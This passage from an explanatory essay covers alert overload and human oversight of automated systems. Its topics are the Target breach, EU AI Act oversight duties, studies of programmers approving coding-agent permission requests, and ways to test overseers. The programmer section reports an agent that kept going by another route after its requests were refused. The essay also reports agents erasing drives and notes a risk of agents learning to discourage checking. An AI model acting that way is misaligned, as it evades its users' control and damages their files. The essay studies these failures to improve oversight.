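| 30 November | Most tills are infected. The attackers install programs to move the data out, and a detection system made by FireEye raises urgent alerts about the same server. |
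| 2–3 December | The attackers install updated versions, FireEye raises more alerts, and stolen data begin to leave the network. |
| 12 December | The Department of Justice contacts Target. |
| 15 December | Target removes most of the malicious software. |

The FireEye alerts went to Target's security staff about two days before the first data left the company, but the staff did not react. The software could have deleted the malicious programs automatically, but the security team had not allowed it to. Target's executives said they knew nothing of the theft until the Department of Justice called, so the warning had gone no further than the staff responsible for handling it.

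The Senate staff could not establish why the firm did not act on the alerts. Their report does not say whether the alerts went unopened or whether someone opened them and decided they were harmless. It also omits how many other alerts arrived that week and how many analysts were on duty, so we cannot compare load with capacity. The theft took place around Thanksgiving, a busy shopping period, which might have increased the load or reduced the staff, but this is speculation.

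The report contains hints of other causes. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", which would not have helped an analyst see that this case was serious. The Senate staff suggest that analysts might have taken it for a false positive if the system often raised alarms, in which case they would have learned to expect false ones. Several of Target's decisions also mattered. Automatic deletion was switched off, so every detection needed a human response. Target also appears to have failed to separate its most sensitive systems from the part of the network open to contractors, and a former manager said that the company rarely required a second proof of identity from minor contractors.

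The evidence supports the claims that Target failed to respond and that its defences had weaknesses, but it does not favour overload over other explanations. The Senate staff relied on press reports and outside experts because Target had not finished its own investigation, and the account of the ignored alerts came mainly from one Bloomberg Businessweek article.

### Warnings that came to nothing

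Anyone who studies a disaster already knows which warnings were correct. The Senate report mentions that Visa had published two warnings, in April and August 2013, about the kind of software the thieves used. Other retailers could have ignored the same warnings and not been robbed, and no committee would have investigated them.

Suppose 100 retailers receive such a warning, 80 ignore it and 20 act on it. If 4 of the 80 and 1 of the 20 are later robbed, the risk is 5% in both groups, so acting on the warning made no difference. But an investigator who studied only the five robberies would find that four of the retailers had ignored the warning, and might well blame management.

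The same thing happens with a single firm's alerts. An investigator who starts from the bank's missed frauds will find an unopened flag behind every one. The reviewer has 126 unopened flags, 120 of them on honest payments, and doesn't yet know which are which. Target's decision to switch off automatic deletion may have protected its tills from software that could delete a legitimate program by mistake in the busiest week of the year, though the decision looks foolish after the theft.

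The objection is serious for single cases such as Target, and it applies equally to explanations that blame an analyst and those that blame the firm. It is weaker against the staffing calculation, which includes all 126 flags, and reviewing them is still worthwhile even though 120 would come to nothing. The bank could have done this calculation before losing any money. The Italian inspection study also avoids much of the problem, because the researchers did not choose banks for having suffered a scandal.

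A firm can collect similar evidence about itself by investigating a random sample of the alerts it would otherwise ignore. If it investigates 1,000 and finds nothing, ignoring the rest may be sensible, unless missing a single real one could be ruinous. After a disaster, the firm can ask outside experts to judge a set of old alerts, including the one that warned of the disaster, without telling them which it is. If most of the experts also dismiss that alert, the firm should be slow to blame the person who originally dismissed it.

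People judging a firm in hindsight can overlook failures as well as exaggerate them. If nobody discovers a theft, nobody learns that a warning could have prevented it, so a firm with no known disasters has not necessarily handled its warnings well.

### Comparing the individual, the team and the firm

Each level of analysis suits different failures and suggests different remedies.

| Level | What it explains | Evidence to look for | Remedies |
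|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Why a person overlooks, misreads or dismisses a correct alert | She responds less when she is busier, after many false alarms, or when the display is worse | More time per alert, fewer false alarms, clearer displays, training |
| Team | Why two people check the same alert and nobody checks another, or why nobody combines the facts | Overlapping checks, alerts with no named owner, one colleague whom everybody consults | Separate shares, named owners, feedback on each person's own checks |
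| Firm | Why there are too few reviewers, why alerts reach people who cannot act, or why ignoring them pays | A step where warnings pile up, losses that fall on another department, a change in response after a change in rules | More staff, a different threshold, authority to act, different penalties and rewards |

The best remedy depends on which step holds up the warnings. If training cuts the reviewer's time per flag from 5 minutes to 4 without reducing her accuracy, she will open 105 flags and stop 5 frauds instead of 4. Adding a second reviewer instead raises the total to 8 if the two divide the flags, and another half-time reviewer brings it to 10. If only one manager can block payments and has time for 4 a day, none of these changes will stop a fifth fraud until the bank gives someone else that authority.

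Most of the remedies in the table, including those for individuals, need a manager's approval because a reviewer cannot redesign her own screen or reset the software. The recommendations should therefore usually go to managers, even when the cause is a confusing display or a habit of dismissing alerts.

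## What overload means for human oversight of algorithmic decisions

Many laws now require organisations to have a person supervise software that makes decisions about people, so that someone notices and corrects its mistakes. The supervisor may fail because she has too many decisions to check, because the software is so often right that she stops checking, because the screen hides what matters, or because her employer gives her no power to change anything. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have such rules, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), but the European Union's AI Act is more specific.

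### What the AI Act requires

The Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system and put it on the market, from deployers, which use it in their work. Its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants or assesses asylum claims. The European Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A bank's software for scoring loan applicants would be high-risk, but the bank's fraud filter probably would not, because the Act excludes financial fraud detection from that category.

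The oversight duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, the National Law Review reported that month. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules.

| Clause | Who must act | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with a suitable interface |
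| 14(2) | – | States the aim of oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| 14(3) | Provider and deployer | Build oversight measures into the system, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out |
| 14(4)(a) | Provider | Enable the overseer to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to watch for malfunctions |
| 14(4)(b) | Provider | Enable her to remain aware of automation bias |
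| 14(4)(c) | Provider | Enable her to interpret the output correctly |
| 14(4)(d) | Provider | Enable her to disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system |
| 14(4)(e) | Provider | Enable her to stop the system safely |
| 14(5) | Provider and deployer | For remote biometric identification, have two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions |
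| 26(1) | Deployer | Use the system according to the provider's instructions |
| 26(2) | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| 26(3) | – | Leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources for oversight |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider if it may pose a serious risk |
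| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months |

All these duties fall on organisations. The provider must make it possible for the overseer to override the system, but the Act doesn't fine her if she fails to override it. Her own obligation to check carefully comes from her job.

Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum caseload. A deployer could argue that it has complied by giving a trained person an override button, even if she has 15 seconds for each case. A regulator could reply that such oversight is not effective, or that "support" includes enough time. The text of Article 14, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate".

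The Act's duty concerning automation bias can miss the cause of a failure. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act explicitly places this duty on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. But automation bias also depends on workload, training and the working environment, which the deployer controls. They think a court could plausibly read Article 26 as giving deployers a similar duty. They also expect some providers to only tell overseers that the bias exists. Such a notice may not help much, since adding the word "Verify" to the automated instructions had no effect in the earlier flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues.

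### What the employer has to supply

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists assumptions that make oversight look more reliable than it is, including that the system will hand over difficult cases, that its recommendations don't influence people, and that the overseer knows what to do and has the authority to do it. The EDPS argues that if the overseer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even though a person signed it. The document does not offer legal interpretation.

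In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions for effective oversight, which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has adopted. The overseer must have a way to intervene, the information to judge the decision, enough control over her own actions to override it, and intentions that fit the role. Employers affect all four, including her intentions, because they set her targets.

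From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used a profiling system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. More time would have helped advisers who were rushing, but not those whose managers had told them not to change the classifications.

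Employers can influence decisions without prohibiting anything. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce discrimination, and others from a system without that safeguard. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This suggests that even an overseer with plenty of time may approve a discriminatory decision if she thinks her employer would prefer it.

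The EDPS therefore asks organisations to give reviewers enough time, train them on real examples of the system's failures, and protect those who override it. When a reviewer misses a critical alert, the EDPS wants investigators to ask why the system gave the reviewer too many alerts to manage, rather than why the reviewer failed to stop the problem.

### A capacity check

Before relying on an overseer, an organisation can calculate how many decisions she has time to review. At t minutes per decision, she can review 60/t an hour. If k overseers each work H hours a day and the system makes N decisions a day, the share they can review is

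60 × k × H / (t × N)

up to a maximum of 100%. The table applies this to one reviewer at the bank, who has 7 hours a day.

| Minutes per decision | Decisions an hour | Decisions a day | Share of the 210 flags | Share of all 10,000 payments | Reviewers needed to check every payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 840 | 100% | 8.4% | 12 |
| 2 | 30 | 210 | 100% | 2.1% | 48 |
| 5 | 12 | 84 | 40% | 0.84% | 119 |
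| 20 | 3 | 21 | 10% | 0.21% | 476 |

At 5 minutes per decision, the bank can truthfully say that a person reviews 40% of the flags or less than 1% of the software's decisions. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a customer whose stolen payment the software never flagged, because releasing that payment was also an automated decision. An organisation that claims human oversight should therefore state which decisions it is counting.

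The time per decision has to be measured by watching people do the job properly, because an employer could otherwise pass the check by assuming that 30 seconds is enough. Requiring two people to confirm each decision separately halves the number of decisions that the same staff can review.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists were similarly short of time. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. If a fair check takes a minute, a participant could cover only 20 answers, or 24%. Many tried to check every answer anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or work out what kinds of mistake the AI made. The workshops were small and collected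 ideas for better interfaces, so they are evidence of how people experience the task but not of how many errors they miss.

The work of overseeing AI agents grows with the number of agents as well as the number of people they affect. If an agent asks for approval every 2 minutes and the user needs 30 seconds to judge each request, one agent takes up 15 minutes of every hour and four take up the whole hour. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list failures they expect as agents start to work together, including oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene.

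Failing the check establishes that nobody can properly review every decision. Passing it establishes only that there is enough time.

### Programmers who supervise AI agents

Programmers have more experience than most people supervising AI agents, because coding agents edit files and run commands on their computers and often ask permission first. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of the agent's record of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

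In the interviews, programmers gave several reasons for not reading permission requests, and sometimes one person gave more than one. One programmer said "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests", which is a complaint about capacity. The same programmer also reported no longer caring after seeing many similar requests, which suggests a learned expectation or a habit. Another had three hours to deliver some work and decided not to read anything. A shorter queue would have helped with the lack of capacity more than with the indifference, and a later deadline would have helped the programmer who was short of time.

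In the survey, 77% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. These rules are sensible, but they work only if a risky request looks risky and the agent complies with a refusal. One interviewee refused several requests, then found that the agent had stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new method stayed within the limits.

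Salerno and colleagues relied on self-reports and recruited many respondents through professional contacts and social media. Careless users may be less likely to volunteer or to admit to carelessness. The survey therefore shows that these habits are common among respondents, but not how often they lead to harm.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. In 158 of these, the agent did confirmed damage, such as erasing a drive. Another 49 demonstrated how an attacker could cause damage, and 83 described a weakness without showing an effect. An AI agent classified the reports and the researchers checked its work.

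Problems with user review contributed to the harm in 105 of the 290 reports, or 36%. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not explain what would happen. Six reports had both problems. The AI model's mistakes also contributed to the harm in 168 reports, and failures of the software that runs its commands contributed in 218.

Most of the 80 users had turned the prompts off, so they had no warning to overlook. Zhong and colleagues explain that these users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. A rough calculation supports this explanation. In the interface study by Hossain and colleagues, people took about 16 seconds to answer a bare prompt and 33 seconds when the prompt stated the consequence of the action. At those speeds, 300 prompts would take about 82 or 166 minutes. Stating the consequence would have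 helped people who read the prompts, but the extra time might also have led more people to turn them off.

The other 31 reports are mainly about presentation. A user who approves the command "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code setup.py contains to run, and the prompt doesn't show that code. As with report.csv in the interface study, more time would not help unless the user opened the file.

The reports cannot be used to estimate how often review fails, because nobody files a public complaint when a user reads a prompt and stops a deletion, and some people who lose files never mention it online. The 36% is therefore a share of known problems and does not measure how likely an overseer is to miss one.

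### Designing the work around the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising automation makes people worse at supervising it. Someone who lets an agent write her code gets less practice at coding, so she becomes less able to recognise the agent's bad code. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The machine takes over the routine work and leaves the person to handle emergencies with less practice.

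Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to treat overseers' mental needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. Developers could ask overseers to record their own decisions before seeing the agent's, or to state what evidence would change their minds. Developers could also group related actions for overseers to judge together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also stop rewarding overseers for how much work they approve, and avoid assigning oversight to anyone who benefits from an approval.

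They add that poor oversight could make the agents worse. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may come to produce confident summaries that discourage checking. They base this prediction on related research on flattery by chatbots and present it as a potential risk.

The main objection to these measures is that many of them take time an overloaded person does not have. Suppose the bank's reviewer must write down her own view of each payment before she sees the software's explanation, which adds a minute per flag. At 6 minutes per flag, she reviews 70 flags a day instead of 84. The rule then stops more frauds only if it raises her chance of recognising one by more than a fifth, for example from 70% to over 84%. A rule like this makes more sense for a few serious decisions than for a long queue.

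A second objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned not to trust every result from a search engine. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people pages to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and people have to follow its plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. They explain why overseeing an agent is harder than judging search results, but much of the evidence that people lose skills comes from self-reports and early studies, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. They collect and propose remedies but do not test them, so the paper does not establish which ones are worth adopting.

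### Sending people fewer decisions

Another response is to let software handle the routine decisions and ask a person only about the risky ones. Zhong and colleagues propose a system for files, YoloFS, that lets an agent make changes in a temporary copy. The user reviews the changes at the end, and they become permanent only if the user accepts them. The agent asks permission beforehand only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key, because the user can't undo that access later.

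In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the harm in 8. In the other 3, the harmful changes appeared to fit the task, and YoloFS held them for the user to accept or reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. The method protects files well because software can usually restore them. It would not help with a payment that has left the bank or a rejected applicant who has taken another job.

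Postponing a decision can also move the load to the end of the day. If an agent changes 300 files and the user needs 20 seconds to review each one, she has 100 minutes of work left when she expected to be finished.

The main objection is that choosing which decisions a person sees is itself a decision, and it can be wrong. Suppose the bank adds a filter that sends the reviewer the 84 most suspicious payments and releases the other 126. If 9 of the 10 frauds are among the 84, she can stop 9 a day instead of 4, but the filter releases the tenth without anyone reviewing it, and that customer loses money.

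The bank can oversee the filter by having her check some of the payments it releases. If she examines 10 of the 126 at random each day, she will find a fraud about once every 13 working days. If thieves learn to avoid the filter and 4 frauds a day get past it, she will find one about every 3 days. The bank would probably notice the change within a month, after losing about 60 more payments to thieves. The checks would take 50 minutes a day, leaving her time for only 74 of the flags the filter sends her.

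The EDPS raises the same difficulty about reviewing only a sample of decisions. By the time a reviewer finds a mistake, the decision has already taken effect, and people whose cases the reviewer did not sample may never learn of mistakes in them. The EDPS suggests reviewing more cases where the system is uncertain or the risk is high, and including different groups of people in the sample.

Users may not be good at designing the filter either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an AI reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The rules stopped fewer actions that exceeded the agent's instructions than either alternative did. People who wrote rules mostly chose "ask", which returned the decisions to them later, and people explicitly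 approved most of the actions that went too far. Reducing the number of requests therefore doesn't guarantee that people will refuse the right ones.

### Requiring institutions to justify the system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot reliably perform the oversight that most of them require. He argues that such policies make matters worse by legitimizing flawed systems. An agency can adopt an unreliable algorithm and answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. When the algorithm causes harm, that person gets the blame.

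Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the case before the agency could use the system. His proposal puts the burden of proof on the institution instead of relying on an overseer to catch mistakes one at a time.

In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust students' grades according to their schools' past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm. Someone had to decide before results day whether it was fair to mark a student down because of how earlier students at her school had done. Even a large staff of attentive reviewers could not have settled that by checking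 grades one by one.

However, reviewers cannot foresee every failure before a system is used. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all the sequences of actions a flexible agent might take, which is why they want people to supervise it while it runs. Conditions also change, as when thieves adopt a new method. Under Green's proposal, people would still need to do some monitoring afterwards.

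The reviewers who approve systems can be overloaded too. If a government proposes 200 systems a year and each takes 10 working days to examine properly, it needs about nine full-time examiners. With only two, it will either delay useful systems or approve them without reading the evidence. Rejecting a flawed algorithm can also do harm if the people who made the decisions before were slower or less fair, so the justification should compare the algorithm with whatever it would replace.

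### Matching the response to the cause

The three responses are compatible, and Mitchell and colleagues' own proposals include limits on what agents must ask about. But which response will help most depends on why the overseer is failing.

Reducing the number of decisions an overseer must check helps immediately if she has too many, but it may not help at all if she has learned that the system is almost always right. Suppose an overseer at a bank checks 50 automated loan decisions a day at 5 minutes each, which takes 250 minutes and doesn't overload her. If 1 decision in 500 is wrong, she will see an average of one mistake every 10 working days, or one for every 2,500 minutes of checking. Halving her caseload at random would give her more free time but no more reason to look carefully, because the error rate would stay the same.

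Choosing the cases by risk would help more. If the software picks out the 5 most doubtful decisions each day, and these include four-fifths of the mistakes, about 1 in 63 of the cases she sees will be wrong. She then needs about five hours of checking, instead of six working days, to find a mistake. This rate is still low, and in the luggage experiments people missed 30% of the targets when 1 image in 100 contained one. A mistake will also get past the filter once every 50 working days on average.

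A low volume of prompts also does not guarantee that people pay attention. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, more than four in five of those who saw the dangerous command early in a session, after few other prompts, approved it.

An overseer whose screen leaves out the evidence needs different information, which a shorter queue or a filter won't provide. A Polish adviser whose manager forbade changes needed a different manager or a rule protecting her. If a system's purpose or method is unacceptable, as critics said of the exam algorithm, the institution has to change or abandon the system.

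### Measuring whether oversight works

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. By this standard, a person who reviews every decision and changes nothing is ineffective if any of the decisions were harmful, and a person who overrides correct decisions can make the system worse.

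The most direct way to test human oversight is to plant known mistakes and count how many the overseer catches. Airports do this by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images, and the software immediately shows screeners whether they caught each one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors in an agent's output and giving overseers a break, a different task or more training when they miss them.

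Measuring a reviewer's performance accurately takes many planted cases. If the bank plants two frauds a day among the flags its reviewer opens, she will have seen 20 after two weeks. If she catches 14, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. To estimate it to within 5 percentage points, the bank would need about 320 planted frauds, or 160 working days, during which she might improve or become less careful.

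Planted cases can also change how well an overseer performs. The loan overseer normally meets a mistake every 10 days. If the bank plants one a day, mistakes become 11 times as common, and she may look harder because she expects to find them. Her extra care would be a good reason to keep planting cases, but her score would not predict how well she would do without them. The test also covers only mistakes that somebody has thought of, and the bank must make sure that no planted decision reaches a real customer.

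Organisations often measure how frequently people override the system, because the figure is easy to collect. An external audit of VioGén, Spanish software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This could mean that the officers were careless or that the software was usually right. Suppose the software is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and officers follow it 95% of the time, overriding it in 50 cases. Overriding exactly the 50 mistakes would leave no errors, while overriding 50 cases at random would leave about 95, nearly twice as many as the software would make alone.

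Review times can expose the worst cases, such as an overseer who approves a 30-page file in 4 seconds without reading it. But a long review doesn't prove that the overseer read the file, and a short one may mean that she has become more skilled. If managers reward longer reviews, overseers can leave files open while they do something else. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, since an employer could use the data to judge employees instead of improving their conditions.

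A better test would use old decisions whose outcomes are known. The bank could take 1,000 past loan applications and compare the number of mistakes the software makes alone with the number that remain after overseers review its decisions at their normal pace. If the overseers do not reduce the number, the bank should change the arrangement before relying on it. The test would provide some of the evidence Green asks for, but it is limited because the bank does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

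Some decisions have no agreed right answer against which to test an overseer. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of recruitment software whose provider considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the software selects 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the software fails the provider's standard. An overseer might still judge the selection fair after reading the applications, and European courts tend to decide discrimination cases more on context than on such ratios. A test that marked her wrong would measure whether she agreed with the provider.

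Proving in court that an overseer had automation bias is even harder. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision will rarely be enough, because anyone can make one mistake for many reasons. They expect experts to examine the overseers' working conditions, including the instructions they received and the time recorded for each decision. The logs that deployers must keep could make this fairly simple in extreme cases. If one person approved 400 decisions in a 420-minute day, and a proper review takes 5 minutes, reviewing them all properly would have taken 2,000 minutes, almost five times as long as she had. A regulator could establish this from the logs without knowing anything about her state of mind.
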